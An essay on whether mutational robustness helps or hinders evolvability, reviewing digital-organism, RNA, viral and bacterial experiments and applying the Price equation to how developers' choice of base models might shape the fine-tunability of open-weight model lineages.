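A mutation changes an organism's genes, or genotype, and may change its traits, or phenotype, such as the shape of a molecule or the speed at which a virus multiplies. Mutations that make no difference to survival or reproduction are neutral. Most of the others are harmful and a few are beneficial. Natural selection acts only on differences between phenotypes, so if robustness makes most mutations neutral, selection has fewer differences to act on, and a robust population should take longer to adapt when its environment changes.

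Some kinds of robustness clearly hinder adaptation. *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* (Lenski, Barrick and Ofria, 2006) gives the example of the machinery that proofreads newly copied genes. It protects a genome by preventing copying errors, some of which would have been useful. The effect of spare gene copies is less clear. A second copy can hide the benefit of a mutation in the first, but it also lets one copy evolve a new function while the other keeps the old one.

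The opposite view is that robustness helps adaptation. A population that tolerates mutations keeps the individuals that carry them, so over many generations its members become genetically different while still looking alike. Biologists call these hidden differences cryptic variation. A robust population has more of them, and some may begin to affect the organisms' traits when the environment changes or another mutation occurs.

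### Survival of the flattest

Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, tested whether robustness can be a greater advantage than fast reproduction. They used digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. The team started two populations from each of 40 different ancestors and kept them in identical environments, but one population in each pair mutated at four times the rate of the other.

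In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program in the low-mutation population copied itself much faster than its counterpart in the high-mutation population. The researchers made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the slower copier won once the mutation rate was high enough.

Biologists often picture genotypes as places on a map, where neighbouring places differ by one mutation and height represents the rate of reproduction. A press release from Caltech described the faster programs as sitting on a "high and narrow peak", where almost any mutation sharply slows reproduction. The slower programs occupied a lower but flatter hill, where most mutants reproduced nearly as fast as the originals.

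Suppose a fast program makes 10 copies in the time that a slow one makes 7, and that 90 per cent of mutations ruin the fast program but only 50 per cent ruin the slow one. If each copy carries *U* new mutations on average and a fraction *h* of them are ruinous, the share of copies that still work is e^(−*Uh*). With 0.2 mutations per copy, the fast program leaves 8.4 working copies and the slow one 6.3. With 2 mutations per copy, the figures are 1.7 and 2.6. The slow program leaves more working copies once the rate exceeds about 0.9 mutations per copy.

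At high mutation rates, a lineage's success depends on all its mutants, not only on its best member. Wilke and Adami (2003) noted that a population can raise its average fitness even while its individuals copy themselves more slowly, if they become robust enough. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, reported the same effect in two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. Such evidence needs careful interpretation, according to *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases*. Ultraviolet light, for instance, may damage an RNA virus in several ways, and a population that has adapted to withstand one stress is not necessarily robust in general.

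Selection raises robustness only when mutations are common in the population as a whole. Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, give the condition as *PNμ* ≫ 1, where *P* is the number of individuals, *N* the number of genes and *μ* the mutation rate. With 100 individuals, ten genes and a mutation rate of one in 100,000, the product is 0.01. Nearly all individuals are then genetically identical, so selection has no differences in robustness to act on. With a million individuals, the product is 100. Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, confirmed the effect of population size in the laboratory. They evolved proteins under the same selection and mutation rate in populations of different sizes, and the proteins from the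 larger population became more robust.

In all these cases the environment stayed the same, and the robust lineages won because they lost fewer offspring. These cases don't show whether robust lineages would also find new adaptations faster. In *The Role of Pleiotropy and Epistasis on Evolvability and Robustness*, Mehra and Hintze (2024) simulated both finding a higher fitness peak and staying on it. They started populations of 100 organisms on a low peak, with a higher peak seven trait changes away across a valley of low fitness.

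At low mutation rates, few populations crossed the valley. At higher rates crossings became common, but the descendants of the first organism to arrive often failed to take over, and more robust organisms that crossed later replaced them. In a separate test at a high mutation rate, one organism on the higher peak, with a fitness of 1.0, competed against 99 on the lower peak, with a fitness of 0.7. The lone organism won less than 10 per cent of the time when it was very sensitive to mutation and its rivals were very robust, but more than 70 per cent of the time when it was robust and its rivals were sensitive. The researchers deliberately exaggerated these differences in sensitivity. They also measured both robustness and evolvability by how many traits an average mutation changes, so in their model an organism that gains one loses the other by definition.

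### A shape that many sequences share

Wagner avoided this either-or choice by using the fact that many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape. A chain of 12 units has about 17 million possible sequences but only 57 shapes, according to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*. At 20 units, 95 per cent of sequences fold into a tenth of the shapes. Sequences with the same shape often form a neutral network, in which a series of single mutations, each preserving the shape, can turn any sequence into any other.

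An imaginary molecule has four units, each of which can be A, C, G or U. It has 256 possible sequences, each with 12 neighbours that differ from it in one unit. The molecule forms a loop whenever its sequence ends in GC, and a hook only if its sequence is AAAA or CAAA.

| | Loop | Hook |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that form the shape | 16 | 2 |
| Neighbours of each sequence with the same shape | 6 | 1 |
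| Neighbours of each sequence with another shape | 6 | 11 |
| Sequences with another shape that border on the whole network | 96 | 20 |

Individually, the less robust hook sequences have more new shapes within reach (at most 11, against 6 for the loop sequences). But the 16 loop sequences together border 96 other sequences, while the hook sequences border only 20. Some of the 96 will share a shape, yet even 24 different shapes would be more than the hook sequences could reach.

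A population has to spread over its network before it can benefit. Suppose it begins as many copies of the loop sequence AAGC, and any molecule that loses the loop dies. Half of all mutants keep the loop and survive, and after a few generations the population includes sequences such as CUGC, which have neighbours that AAGC lacks. In a population of hooks, eleven out of twelve mutants die, and the survivors stay close to their starting sequence.

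Wagner defines the robustness of a shape as the average robustness of all the sequences that form it. Among 75,000 RNA sequences of 30 units, more robust sequences had fewer different shapes next to them (a correlation of −0.64), but among 25,000 shapes, robustness went with having more (0.55). The sign changes because the size of a shape's network, the set of sequences that form it, varies much more than robustness does. The most common shape in his sample was about 1,600 times as common as the rarest, while the most robust sequence was only 37 times as robust as the least. The neighbourhoods of sequences in the same network also overlap little. When he pooled the new shapes found near 100 such sequences, about 60 per cent typically remained after he removed duplicates. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* gives a geometric picture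 of this, in which a larger network has a larger surface and so touches more of its surroundings.

The figure of 0.55 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure has some of the advantage of large networks built into it. Networks are too large to search completely, so Wagner multiplied the variety in each sample by how common the shape was. His simulated populations are a better test. He started with populations of 500 identical sequences, gave every sequence about one mutation per generation, and removed any mutant that lost the shape. After ten generations, populations on a large network had an average of 2,118 new shapes within one mutation, against 874 on a small network. Populations of ten individuals with rare mutations showed the same difference over thousands of generations. Across 4,000 shapes, the association between how common a shape was and the variety within its population's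 reach was modest (0.27).

More variety does not guarantee that a population will find the particular shape it needs. Wagner picked pairs of shapes at random and let a sequence mutate step by step from the first shape to the second. The starting sequence's robustness made almost no difference to how long this took. Half of the searches passed through 63 or more other shapes, so the properties of the starting point soon stopped mattering. How common the target shape was mattered more, since rare shapes took longer to find.

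### How much robustness is best

Wagner's populations never had to adapt to a new environment. In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) used a mathematical model to work out how long such adaptation takes. A population has *N* individuals, and each offspring mutates with probability *μ*. A mutation is neutral with probability *q*, which measures robustness. Otherwise it changes the phenotype to one of the *K* alternatives within reach of that genotype, out of *P* alternatives in all. A neutral mutation leaves the phenotype unchanged but gives the genotype a new set of *K* alternatives.

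At first every alternative is lethal. Then the environment changes, and one of the *P* phenotypes becomes the best. The researchers calculated the average wait until it appears. The population first needs an "adaptable" individual, one with the new phenotype among its *K* alternatives. That individual then needs an offspring with the right mutation. Each generation produces about *NμqK*/*P* new adaptable individuals, a number that rises with robustness. The chance that an adaptable individual's offspring has the new phenotype is *μ*(1 − *q*)/*K*, which falls with robustness.

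The table uses one of the cases that Draghi and colleagues simulated, with 10,000 individuals, a mutation rate of 0.001, *K* = 5 and *P* = 100.

| Robustness *q* | New adaptable individuals | Chance per offspring of an adaptable individual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One every 20 generations | 1 in 5,600 |
| 0.5 | One every 4 generations | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.9 | One every 2 generations | 1 in 50,000 |

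If *q* is 0, every mutation changes the phenotype, so no hidden variety builds up, and a population without adaptable individuals never gains any. If *q* is 1, no mutation changes the phenotype. Adaptation is therefore fastest at an intermediate *q*, and the best value rises as *K* becomes smaller relative to *P*. When *K* equals *P*, every individual is adaptable from the start, so neutral mutations don't help and more robustness always slows adaptation.

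Real genotypes probably have far fewer alternatives within reach than exist in total. For RNA chains of 40 units, Draghi and colleagues estimated that about 19 shapes are within reach (*K*), out of more than 60,000 in total (*P*). A neutral mutation replaced about 30 per cent of the shapes within reach, whereas the model assumes that it replaces all of them. When they changed this assumption, intermediate robustness was still the best. Simulated RNA populations behaved as the model predicted.

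### An early cost and a later gain

The model stops when the first useful phenotype appears. In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, Elena and Sanjuán followed adaptation for up to about 5,000 generations. Their organisms were programs of 100 instructions on the Avida platform. A program that evolves the ability to perform a logical operation, such as AND or NOT, receives more processor time, so it can copy itself faster.

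The researchers evolved 180 lineages under different mutation rates and population sizes and kept the 62 whose most common program could perform the same four operations. They then placed the most fragile and the most robust of these programs, which reproduced at similar rates, in an environment that rewarded four additional operations. There, about 81 per cent of single mutations harmed the fragile program and 0.3 per cent benefited it. For the robust program, 53 per cent were harmful and 6.6 per cent beneficial.

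Although the robust program had about twenty times as many beneficial mutations available, its descendants were behind for roughly the first 50 generations before moving ahead, at a rate of 0.3 mutations per copied genome. At a tenth of that rate, they needed about 650 generations to catch up.

Elena and Sanjuán attribute the slow start to harmful mutations, which do less damage in robust programs, so selection takes longer to remove them. Because the programs reproduce asexually, a beneficial mutation cannot separate from harmful ones in the same genome. In a robust population, a beneficial mutation is more likely to arise in a program that already carries harmful ones, which reduce its advantage. Later, the genetic differences that a robust population has accumulated give it more ways to improve.

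The pattern was weaker across all 62 programs, where robustness and fitness gains had a slight positive correlation in the long run, between 0.1 and 0.2. In a more complex environment, which rewarded 77 operations, the fragile program was ahead at every mutation rate after about 100 generations, and the robust one overtook it by the end only at high rates. Across all 62 programs in that environment, the correlation was negative throughout at both the lowest and the highest rates. The evidence for a long-term benefit of robustness therefore comes mostly from the simple environment.

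### Two viruses, two answers

RNA viruses mutate often and multiply fast, so they are convenient for testing these ideas on real organisms. Researchers had already evolved populations of phi6, an RNA virus that infects bacteria, for 300 generations with either few or many viruses per bacterium. When several viruses infect the same cell, a working gene from one can make up for a damaged gene in another. Lenski and colleagues explain that this protection allowed the viruses' own robustness to decay.

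McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008), in *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, started new populations from robust and fragile viruses and repeatedly exposed them to 45°C. After ten rounds, the descendants of the robust viruses survived the heat better. The two groups had survived heat equally well at the start, according to *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*. McBride and colleagues suggest that selection for robustness can increase the capacity to adapt as a side effect.

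In *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6*, Goldhill, Lee and colleagues (2014) found the same when they began with whole populations. The robust populations adapted faster and further. Much of the improvement came from one mutation in the gene for a protein that breaks open the host cell.

In an experiment on vesicular stomatitis virus, by contrast, a less robust version of the virus adapted better to a new type of host cell than a more robust version did (Cuevas, Moya and Sanjuán, 2009, *A genetic background with low mutational robustness is associated with increased adaptability*).

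The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because they differed in virus, challenge and source of robustness. Surviving brief heat may take only one change to one protein, while adapting to a new host may take several. Robustness also helps little if a virus's neutral networks are small, because the population then stays close to its starting point. The two viruses may differ in network size, but neither experiment measured it.

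Both experiments also compared only high and low robustness, and Draghi and colleagues warned that such comparisons can mislead. If adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of robustness, comparing two strains below that level will suggest that robustness helps, while comparing two above it will suggest that robustness hinders. An experiment would need many strains across a wide range of robustness to show the whole curve. Rigato and Fusco (2020) cite later experiments on the bacterium *E. coli* in which hidden variation helped robust populations adapt, so the positive result is not limited to viruses.

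### Is the paradox back?

Wagner presented his result as resolving a paradox. Mayer and Hansen (2017), in *Evolvability and robustness: A paradox restored*, questioned how general it is. They generated large numbers of random maps from genotypes to phenotypes. Within a single map, phenotypes with larger networks usually had more neighbouring phenotypes, as in RNA. Across maps, however, the more robust ones were on average less evolvable. They concluded that Wagner's rule may hold among the possible forms of one trait but fail between traits.

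Suppose two traits each depend on a gene with 256 possible sequences. The first trait has 4 possible forms and the second has 64. On average, 64 sequences produce each form of the first trait, which probably makes it robust, while only 4 produce each form of the second. But a mutation can change the first trait to at most 3 other forms, and the second to many more.

Mayer and Hansen also objected that RNA shapes are unusual traits because they fall into distinct categories, whereas height and running speed vary along a scale. If height is robust, mutations change it only a little, so selection for taller animals has only small differences to act on, however many genotypes produce the same height. Syrowatka's thesis *Evolvability and Robustness A Paradox in Evolutionary Theory*, which includes their paper, concludes that the relationship between robustness and evolvability depends on the mechanisms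 that shape the map from genotype to phenotype.

In *Why Phenotype Robustness Promotes Phenotype Evolvability*, Wei and Zhang (2017) proved that in random maps the expected evolvability of a phenotype always rises with its expected robustness. The proof strengthens Wagner's conclusion about the forms of a single trait, which Mayer and Hansen's simulations also support. It does much less to answer Mayer and Hansen's point about traits such as height.

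Lenski and colleagues had raised another doubt before Wagner's paper appeared. A mutation may be neutral because it affects nothing important, so a population that drifts among neutral mutations may stay far from any useful change. Harmful mutations do affect important traits. Selection takes time to remove them, so a few may survive long enough for a second mutation to make the combination beneficial. If many adaptations arise this way, the large number of neutral mutations in a robust population matters less than Wagner's argument suggests.

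### When each answer holds

Robust populations need time to accumulate hidden variety, and their robustness has to last that long. In Avida, after about 100 generations, the descendants of the robust program had lost about a quarter of their robustness and those of the fragile program had gained a fifth, but the first group was still clearly more robust. In Wagner's RNA searches, the effect of the starting shape had largely disappeared by the time a sequence reached its target. Robustness is therefore most likely to help over a middle period, after the slow start and before the difference in robustness has worn off.

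Two findings on mutation rate appear to conflict, probably because the populations started differently. Elena and Sanjuán found that the benefits of robustness came sooner at high mutation rates, whereas Draghi and colleagues found that a higher mutation rate, or a larger population, makes robustness more likely to slow adaptation. The populations in Draghi and colleagues' mathematical model had already accumulated hidden variety when the environment changed. If they were large or mutated often, they probably already included some adaptable individuals, so extra neutral mutations helped little. Elena and Sanjuán's digital populations began as identical copies, and frequent mutation let them build up variety quickly. Wilke and colleagues demonstrated a separate reason that high mutation rates favour robust lineages, which applies even if nothing new evolves.

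The effect of robustness also depends on which trait is robust. Elena and Sanjuán describe earlier laboratory work in which proteins with a more stable fold tolerated more mutations and were more likely to evolve new catalytic abilities. The robust trait was the fold, and the trait that changed was catalytic activity. If selection had required a new fold, the same stability might have been an obstacle.

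The source of the robustness also matters. In *Degeneracy*, James Whitacre describes simulated systems of proteins that had the same total set of functions. Some systems contained exact duplicates. In others, the proteins overlapped only partly, so they could replace one another in some conditions but did different things in others, like the two routes by which cells break down glucose. Systems with duplicates were robust, but mutations led them to few new phenotypes. Systems with partial overlap were even more robust and could reach many new phenotypes. Earlier attempts to make simulated organisms adapt faster by simply adding neutral mutations had also achieved little.

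The stable protein is the closest parallel to a base model with good retention. Ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent of the spread over a neutral network, because a developer usually trains one copy of a model rather than a population of variants.

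## Can selection favour the capacity to change itself?

Some lineages adapt faster than others because of their robustness, their higher mutation rate, or the way their genes interact. This ability, called evolvability, may be a side effect of traits that selection favoured for other reasons, and biologists have long disagreed about whether selection can favour evolvability itself. The same doubt applies to open-weight models, since developers may choose the ones that are easiest to fine-tune without making later models any easier to fine-tune.

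### Why biologists doubted it

Selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring now, but evolvability helps only after a useful mutation has occurred. Wagner (2022), in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection*, points out that an organism often acquires fewer than one mutation each time it copies its genome. Suppose an evolvable lineage makes up half of a population but leaves 5 per cent fewer offspring per generation than its rivals. It falls to about 0.6 per cent of the population after 100 generations and about 0.004 per cent after 200. If its first useful mutation takes 300 generations to arrive, the lineage may already be extinct.

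An individual gains little from its own evolvability, because the benefit goes to its descendants. *Natural Selection Promotes Antigenic Evolvability* gives this as one of two main reasons for the controversy over whether selection can favour evolvability. Evolvability belongs to a population, so selection would have to act between populations, where it is relatively weak. The other reason is that the idea seems to require foresight, as if a population could prepare for conditions it has not met. *Wanted* (2026), an article on genes that alter the amount of variation, argues that foresight is unnecessary, because such a gene produces both useful and harmful variants and spreads if the useful ones outweigh the harmful ones.

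The benefit must also stay attached to the lineage that produces it. Wagner's example is a mutator, a mutation that raises a cell's mutation rate by damaging its DNA repair. A mutator may do nothing useful itself, but in a new environment it can give rise to a useful mutation in the same genome. Bacteria mostly copy their genomes whole, so when the useful mutation spreads, the mutator spreads with it. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, so if the two mutations are far apart in the genome, an offspring that inherits the useful one has about an even chance of also inheriting the mutator. After ten generations, only about one in a thousand copies of the useful mutation is still accompanied by the mutator. Even in bacteria, the advantage is usually brief, because once the population has adapted, most new mutations are harmful and selection starts to remove the mutator.

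Draghi and Wagner (2009; this is Günter Wagner, not the author of the RNA studies) cite some biologists who hold that only selection between groups could increase evolvability, and others who accept that selection between individuals could do so, but only where genomes rarely or never mix. Draghi and Wagner add that theorists have offered rebuttals to these objections.

The difficulties shrink if a mutation helps at once and also makes later adaptation easier. Andreas Wagner describes how his group evolved a yellow fluorescent protein inside *E. coli*. For four generations, the team let only the brightest fifth of the cells survive in four populations, kept every cell that glowed yellow in four others, and applied no selection in the remaining four. It then selected all twelve for green light, keeping only the brightest 0.01 per cent of cells in each generation. The populations that had experienced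 strong selection for yellow turned green faster and glowed more brightly.

Several of the mutations that spread in those populations helped the protein fold properly, which made it brighter straight away and protected it against later damaging mutations. This robustness accounted for more than three quarters of each mutation's benefit to adaptation, so the gain in evolvability was larger than the immediate gain that helped the mutation spread.

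### A lineage that won from behind

A more evolvable lineage can also win without an immediate advantage. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) studied a population from a laboratory experiment that had been running for more than 50,000 generations. They revived bacteria frozen at generation 500. Some belonged to the lineage that eventually won and already carried two mutations, in the genes *topA* and *rbs*, that the whole population would carry by generation 1,500. The others belonged to lineages that died out.

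Two clones from the winning lineage and two from the losing ones were all 13 to 23 per cent fitter than the original ancestor, but the future winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the future losers. If this gap had stayed the same, the winners would have gone extinct in about 350 generations.

The winners might have been lucky, with a very useful mutation arising just in time. To test this, the team started ten new populations from each clone and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations, roughly as long as the two types had coexisted. The winners gained 1.8 percentage points more than the losers from the first useful mutation to spread, but were still about 4.5 per cent behind. After 883 generations and several mutations, the researchers took one clone from each population and competed winners against losers. The winners were ahead by 2.1 per cent on average. Some evolved losers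 still beat some evolved winners, but the result makes luck an unlikely explanation.

The winners and losers mutated about equally often. Four evolved clones from the winners had gained 16 mutations in total, and four from the losers had gained 15. But particular mutations affected the two groups differently. A change in *spoT*, a gene that regulates many others, made the original ancestor about 9 per cent fitter. *spoT* mutations appeared in 6 of the 20 evolved winners and in none of the 20 evolved losers. When the team inserted one, it greatly helped a winner but had no significant effect on a loser.

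The losers had a different *topA* mutation, which altered the amino acid next to the one altered in the winners. It gave them an early gain but made the *spoT* mutation neutral, or at least much less useful. Since only 6 of the 20 winners acquired a *spoT* mutation, other interactions between genes probably contributed too.

Less fit microbes generally adapt faster, a pattern that Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025) call the "rule of declining adaptability" in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*. This rule can explain how the winners caught up after starting behind, but not how they overtook their rivals. If a lineage's rate of adaptation depended only on its current fitness, the winners would have slowed to their rivals' rate as they reached the same fitness.

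Selection favoured the more evolvable lineage here, but it did not create that evolvability. The winners' *topA* mutation makes the ancestor about 13 per cent fitter by itself, which is enough to explain its spread, and the mutation left the *spoT* route open only by accident.

Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, worked out mathematically when a lineage can win in this way. If useful mutations are rare, each one spreads through the whole population before the next appears, and a lineage with a large immediate disadvantage normally dies out. In a large asexual population, many useful mutations compete at once, and a lineage must acquire several more before it can take over, so its capacity to acquire good ones can affect whether it wins. In their model, a mutation that makes later mutations more beneficial can spread even if its immediate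 disadvantage exceeds the gain from a typical useful mutation. Mutators, which raise the mutation rate, spread less easily because the rate must rise by several orders of magnitude to have the same effect as a modest increase in the size of later benefits.

In the model, selection can also reduce evolvability. A mutation that rules out all further adaptation can still spread if its immediate benefit is at least about 40 per cent of the fittest individuals' lead over the average.

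### Lineages that had to keep changing

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, set up conditions in which selection could build evolvability step by step. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in unshaken glass vials. Some cells make a great deal of cellulose and form a mat at the surface, and others make none. Each type creates conditions that favour mutants of the other type. Every lineage had to switch repeatedly between the two types, with six days to lose the mat and three to regain it. The researchers started each new vial from a single colony of the required type, so every switch needed a new mutation.

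The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. When a lineage failed to produce the required type in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same group. Lineages could therefore leave offspring, and those that switched reliably left more. This design removed the difficulties that had made biologists sceptical. Evolvability benefited a lineage within days, and the benefits stayed with that lineage because each vial began with one clone.

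One group died out at switch 48. In two others, a lineage with damaged DNA repair took over and mutated 300 to 350 times as often across the whole genome. In the remaining group, the lineage that took over had a mechanism that raised the mutation rate in just one place.

The mechanism works because cells read the letters of a gene in threes. A gene that regulates cellulose production has a seven-letter sequence, GGTGCCC, near its start, which cells sometimes duplicate by mistake when they copy their DNA. The seven extra letters shift the reading of everything that follows, so the gene stops working and the cell makes cellulose. Removing the extra copy restores the gene, and so does adding two more, which brings the extra letters to 21, a multiple of three. The more copies the gene has, the more often these mistakes happen. With six copies, they happened about 10,000 times as often as in the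 ancestor, while the mutation rate in the rest of the genome did not rise. As switching the gene on and off became common, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

The mechanism became established only after the gene had acquired 24 mutations, each of which switched the cells between types. Some weakened the gene's protein, and others made up for this by increasing the gene's activity, which eventually reached 30 times its original level. High activity makes DNA more prone to error, so the seven letters became more likely to duplicate. Each mutation spread because it produced the cell type favoured in the vial at the time. Some histories of mutations happened to make the next switch easier than others did, and the lineages with those histories survived.

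A follow-up experiment showed this more directly. The team founded 32 lineages from a single clone with one extra copy of the sequence, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these died at the next. Those that gained copies instead survived. After ten switches, the surviving lineages averaged eight extra copies, and some had 16. Both routes had produced the required type of cell on the first day and differed only in how easily the cells could change again.

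Faster switching had an unplanned benefit. Among switches from mat to no mat, 21 per cent of those that used the repeated sequence came with an additional mutation, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Some of these mutations were useful. The researchers suggest that a lineage that switches early has more time to adapt in other ways.

The experiment shows that evolvability can itself evolve and is not always merely a by-product, but it shows this under extreme conditions. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) describes the result as proof. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived and expect such strict selection to be uncommon in nature, except perhaps among bacteria that must repeatedly evade an immune system. Without the replacement of dead lineages, all four groups would have died out early.

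The mechanism also prepared the bacteria only for a change their ancestors had already made many times. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar limit in self-copying computer programs. Some populations evolved genomes in which mutations readily restored earlier adaptations, which helped in environments they had experienced before, while higher mutation rates helped in entirely new ones.

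### What changes when a person chooses the parent

A developer can choose a model that is worse today because it will be better after fine-tuning. Suppose a law firm compares two base models. One scores 70 per cent on a legal exam and 74 after a week of fine-tuning, while the other scores 60 and then 80. In nature, a lineage that starts behind has to survive until it catches up, as the winning *E. coli* did. The firm can choose the second model immediately because it already plans to fine-tune whichever model it picks. Before it benefits, it has to accept the lower starting score and pay for trial runs to find out which model improves more.

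This foresight usually covers only one step. The firm wants its own fine-tuning to work but has little reason to care whether a stranger could later fine-tune the result. It may never find out that a derivative it published is very hard to modify. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, made every lineage switch again after each success, so a lineage did not survive if one change prevented the next.

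Fine-tuning a model or adding an adapter starts from all of the parent's weights, much as a bacterium copies its whole genome, so inheritance among models is in one respect more secure than in sexual species. Merging is closer to sex because it mixes the weights of two models, and the result may be less adaptable than the better parent. Even a derivative that starts from all of its parent's weights can be harder to train, since further training can reduce a model's plasticity. The total effect on fine-tunability depends both on which models developers choose and on how much of it the derivatives keep.

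### The Price equation

George Price, an American scientist, published an equation in the early 1970s that separates these two effects. Although he devised it for genetics, *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that it applies to any mode of transmission, including learning and culture. One common form is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a parent's value for some trait, in this case the fine-tunability of a base model, and *z̄* is the average over all parents. Δ*z̄* is the average among the offspring minus the average among the parents.

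Here *w* is a parent's fitness relative to the average parent, and Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is the average, across parents, of each parent's difference from the average trait multiplied by its difference from the average fitness. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring, and zero if the two have no linear relationship.

In the last term, Δ*z* is the average difference between a parent's offspring and the parent. E(*w*Δ*z*) averages this difference over all parents, giving more weight to those with more offspring. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* labels the covariance as change due to selection and the last term as change due to transmission biases.

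Suppose three base models have fine-tunability 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and developers make 6, 3 and 3 derivatives from them. The average fine-tunability is 0.5 and the average number of derivatives is 4.

| Base model | Fine-tunability *z* | Derivatives | Fitness *w* | (*z* − 0.5) × (*w* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 × (−0.25) = 0 |
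| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.75 | (−0.3) × (−0.25) = 0.075 |

The products in the last column add up to 0.225, so their average, the covariance, is 0.075. If every derivative is as fine-tunable as its parent, the last term of the equation is zero and average fine-tunability rises from 0.5 to 0.575. Counting the derivatives directly gives the same answer, since six at 0.8, three at 0.5 and three at 0.2 add up to 6.9, which divided by 12 is 0.575.

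If each derivative is 0.1 less fine-tunable than its parent, the last term becomes −0.1, the total change is 0.075 − 0.1 = −0.025, and the average falls to 0.475. Although developers favoured the most adaptable model, the derivatives are harder to adapt, on average, than the originals. With these numbers, any loss greater than 0.075 per derivative outweighs the effect of selection.

The loss can differ between models. If A's derivatives lose 0.2 and the others lose nothing, the average also falls to 0.475, because half of all derivatives come from A. The last term can also be positive, because further training can improve a model's capacity to learn. For example, mid-training made Llama more responsive to reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics.

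*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* divides the same total differently. It compares a parent's fitness with the average trait of its offspring, *z*′, instead of with its own trait:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*′) + E(*z*′ − *z*)

If only A's derivatives lose 0.2, the covariance in this version is about 0.042 and the other term is about −0.067. The sum is still −0.025, but selection accounts for a smaller share of the change. Okasha's condition requires this covariance to be positive.

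### When a licence does the work

The covariance shows that fine-tunability and derivative counts were correlated, but not why. Suppose A's licence allows commercial use, the licences of B and C forbid it, and developers choose by licence alone. If they still make 6, 3 and 3 derivatives, the covariance is still 0.075 and the average still rises to 0.575. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* gives a similar example, in which rainfall affects both an animal's weight and its number of offspring, so weight and fitness rise together even though weight has no effect on fitness. *Price's equation made clear* (2020) likewise warns that some covariances do not represent selection, even though the equation represents every kind of selection as a covariance.

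The two explanations imply different results if the commercial licence moves from A to C. If developers choose by licence, they make 3, 3 and 6 derivatives, the covariance becomes −0.075, and the average falls to 0.425. If they choose by fine-tunability, the counts remain 6, 3 and 3. Researchers can't rerun a release with a different licence, so they have to compare models with similar terms.

If developers choose base models for their fine-tunability, the next adaptable model should also attract many derivatives. If they choose them for their licences, any gain in average fine-tunability is a coincidence, and it could reverse as soon as a less adaptable model has a better licence.

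### Three levels of selection

Selection can act among the derivatives of one model, among base models, or among the training recipes that laboratories use for their next releases. How long its effects last depends on the level at which it acts.

A developer might choose one of several published fine-tunes of a Qwen model and train it further. The new model inherits the chosen model's weights, so a lineage could in principle become easier to fine-tune with each round. But many lineages stop after one step, as most did in the Granite 3.1 family. Lineages also tend to end when a stronger base model comes out, because developers start again from the new model and lose any fine-tunability the old lineage had gained.

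Among base models, selection works as in the three-model example. When developers prefer A to C, a larger share of the derivatives in use descends from an adaptable parent. This can change the ecosystem quickly because developers choose a parent for each new project. But the next base model normally starts from random weights, so it inherits nothing from A's derivatives.

A laboratory carries forward its recipe, which includes the model's design, the choice of text, the length of pretraining, the weight decay and any mid-training. If all three laboratories in the example repeat their recipes, their next models will again have fine-tunability of about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the average will return to 0.5, however strongly developers preferred A. If the laboratory behind C instead adopts A's recipe, the next models will have about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, and the average will rise to 0.7. A laboratory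 that then finds a better setting for weight decay can add to that gain in the following round. Only changes in recipes can build up from one release to the next. A laboratory could instead continue pretraining an old model, but any loss of plasticity would carry over.

Selection among training recipes depends on laboratories knowing why a model succeeded. If developers chose a model for its licence, a competitor that copies its weight decay has copied the wrong feature, though it may make its own models more adaptable by accident. Selection also depends on laboratories wanting people to modify their models, and some do design releases for that purpose. Laboratories can copy part of a published recipe, such as the choice of training text, without the rest, so the features of a successful model can be inherited separately, as genes can in sexual reproduction.

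The number of rounds is also small. In Barnett and colleagues' experiment, the common ancestor of the lineages that survived to the end appeared only after about 40 switches. A laboratory with two major releases a year would need 20 years to match that. But a laboratory doesn't have to wait for chance mutations, as the bacteria did. It can pretrain several small models with different settings, fine-tune each one, and use the best recipe for its next release. Han and colleagues tested weight decay in much this way, comparing a range of settings without waiting for developers to adopt or reject a released model.

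## Which base models attract the most derivatives?

Alibaba's Qwen family now has more derivatives than any other, judging by the parent models that publishers name on Hugging Face. Those listings provide most of the evidence of which models developers adopt. The size of Qwen's lead depends on the month, the kinds of model counted, and whether a copy in a different file format qualifies as a derivative.

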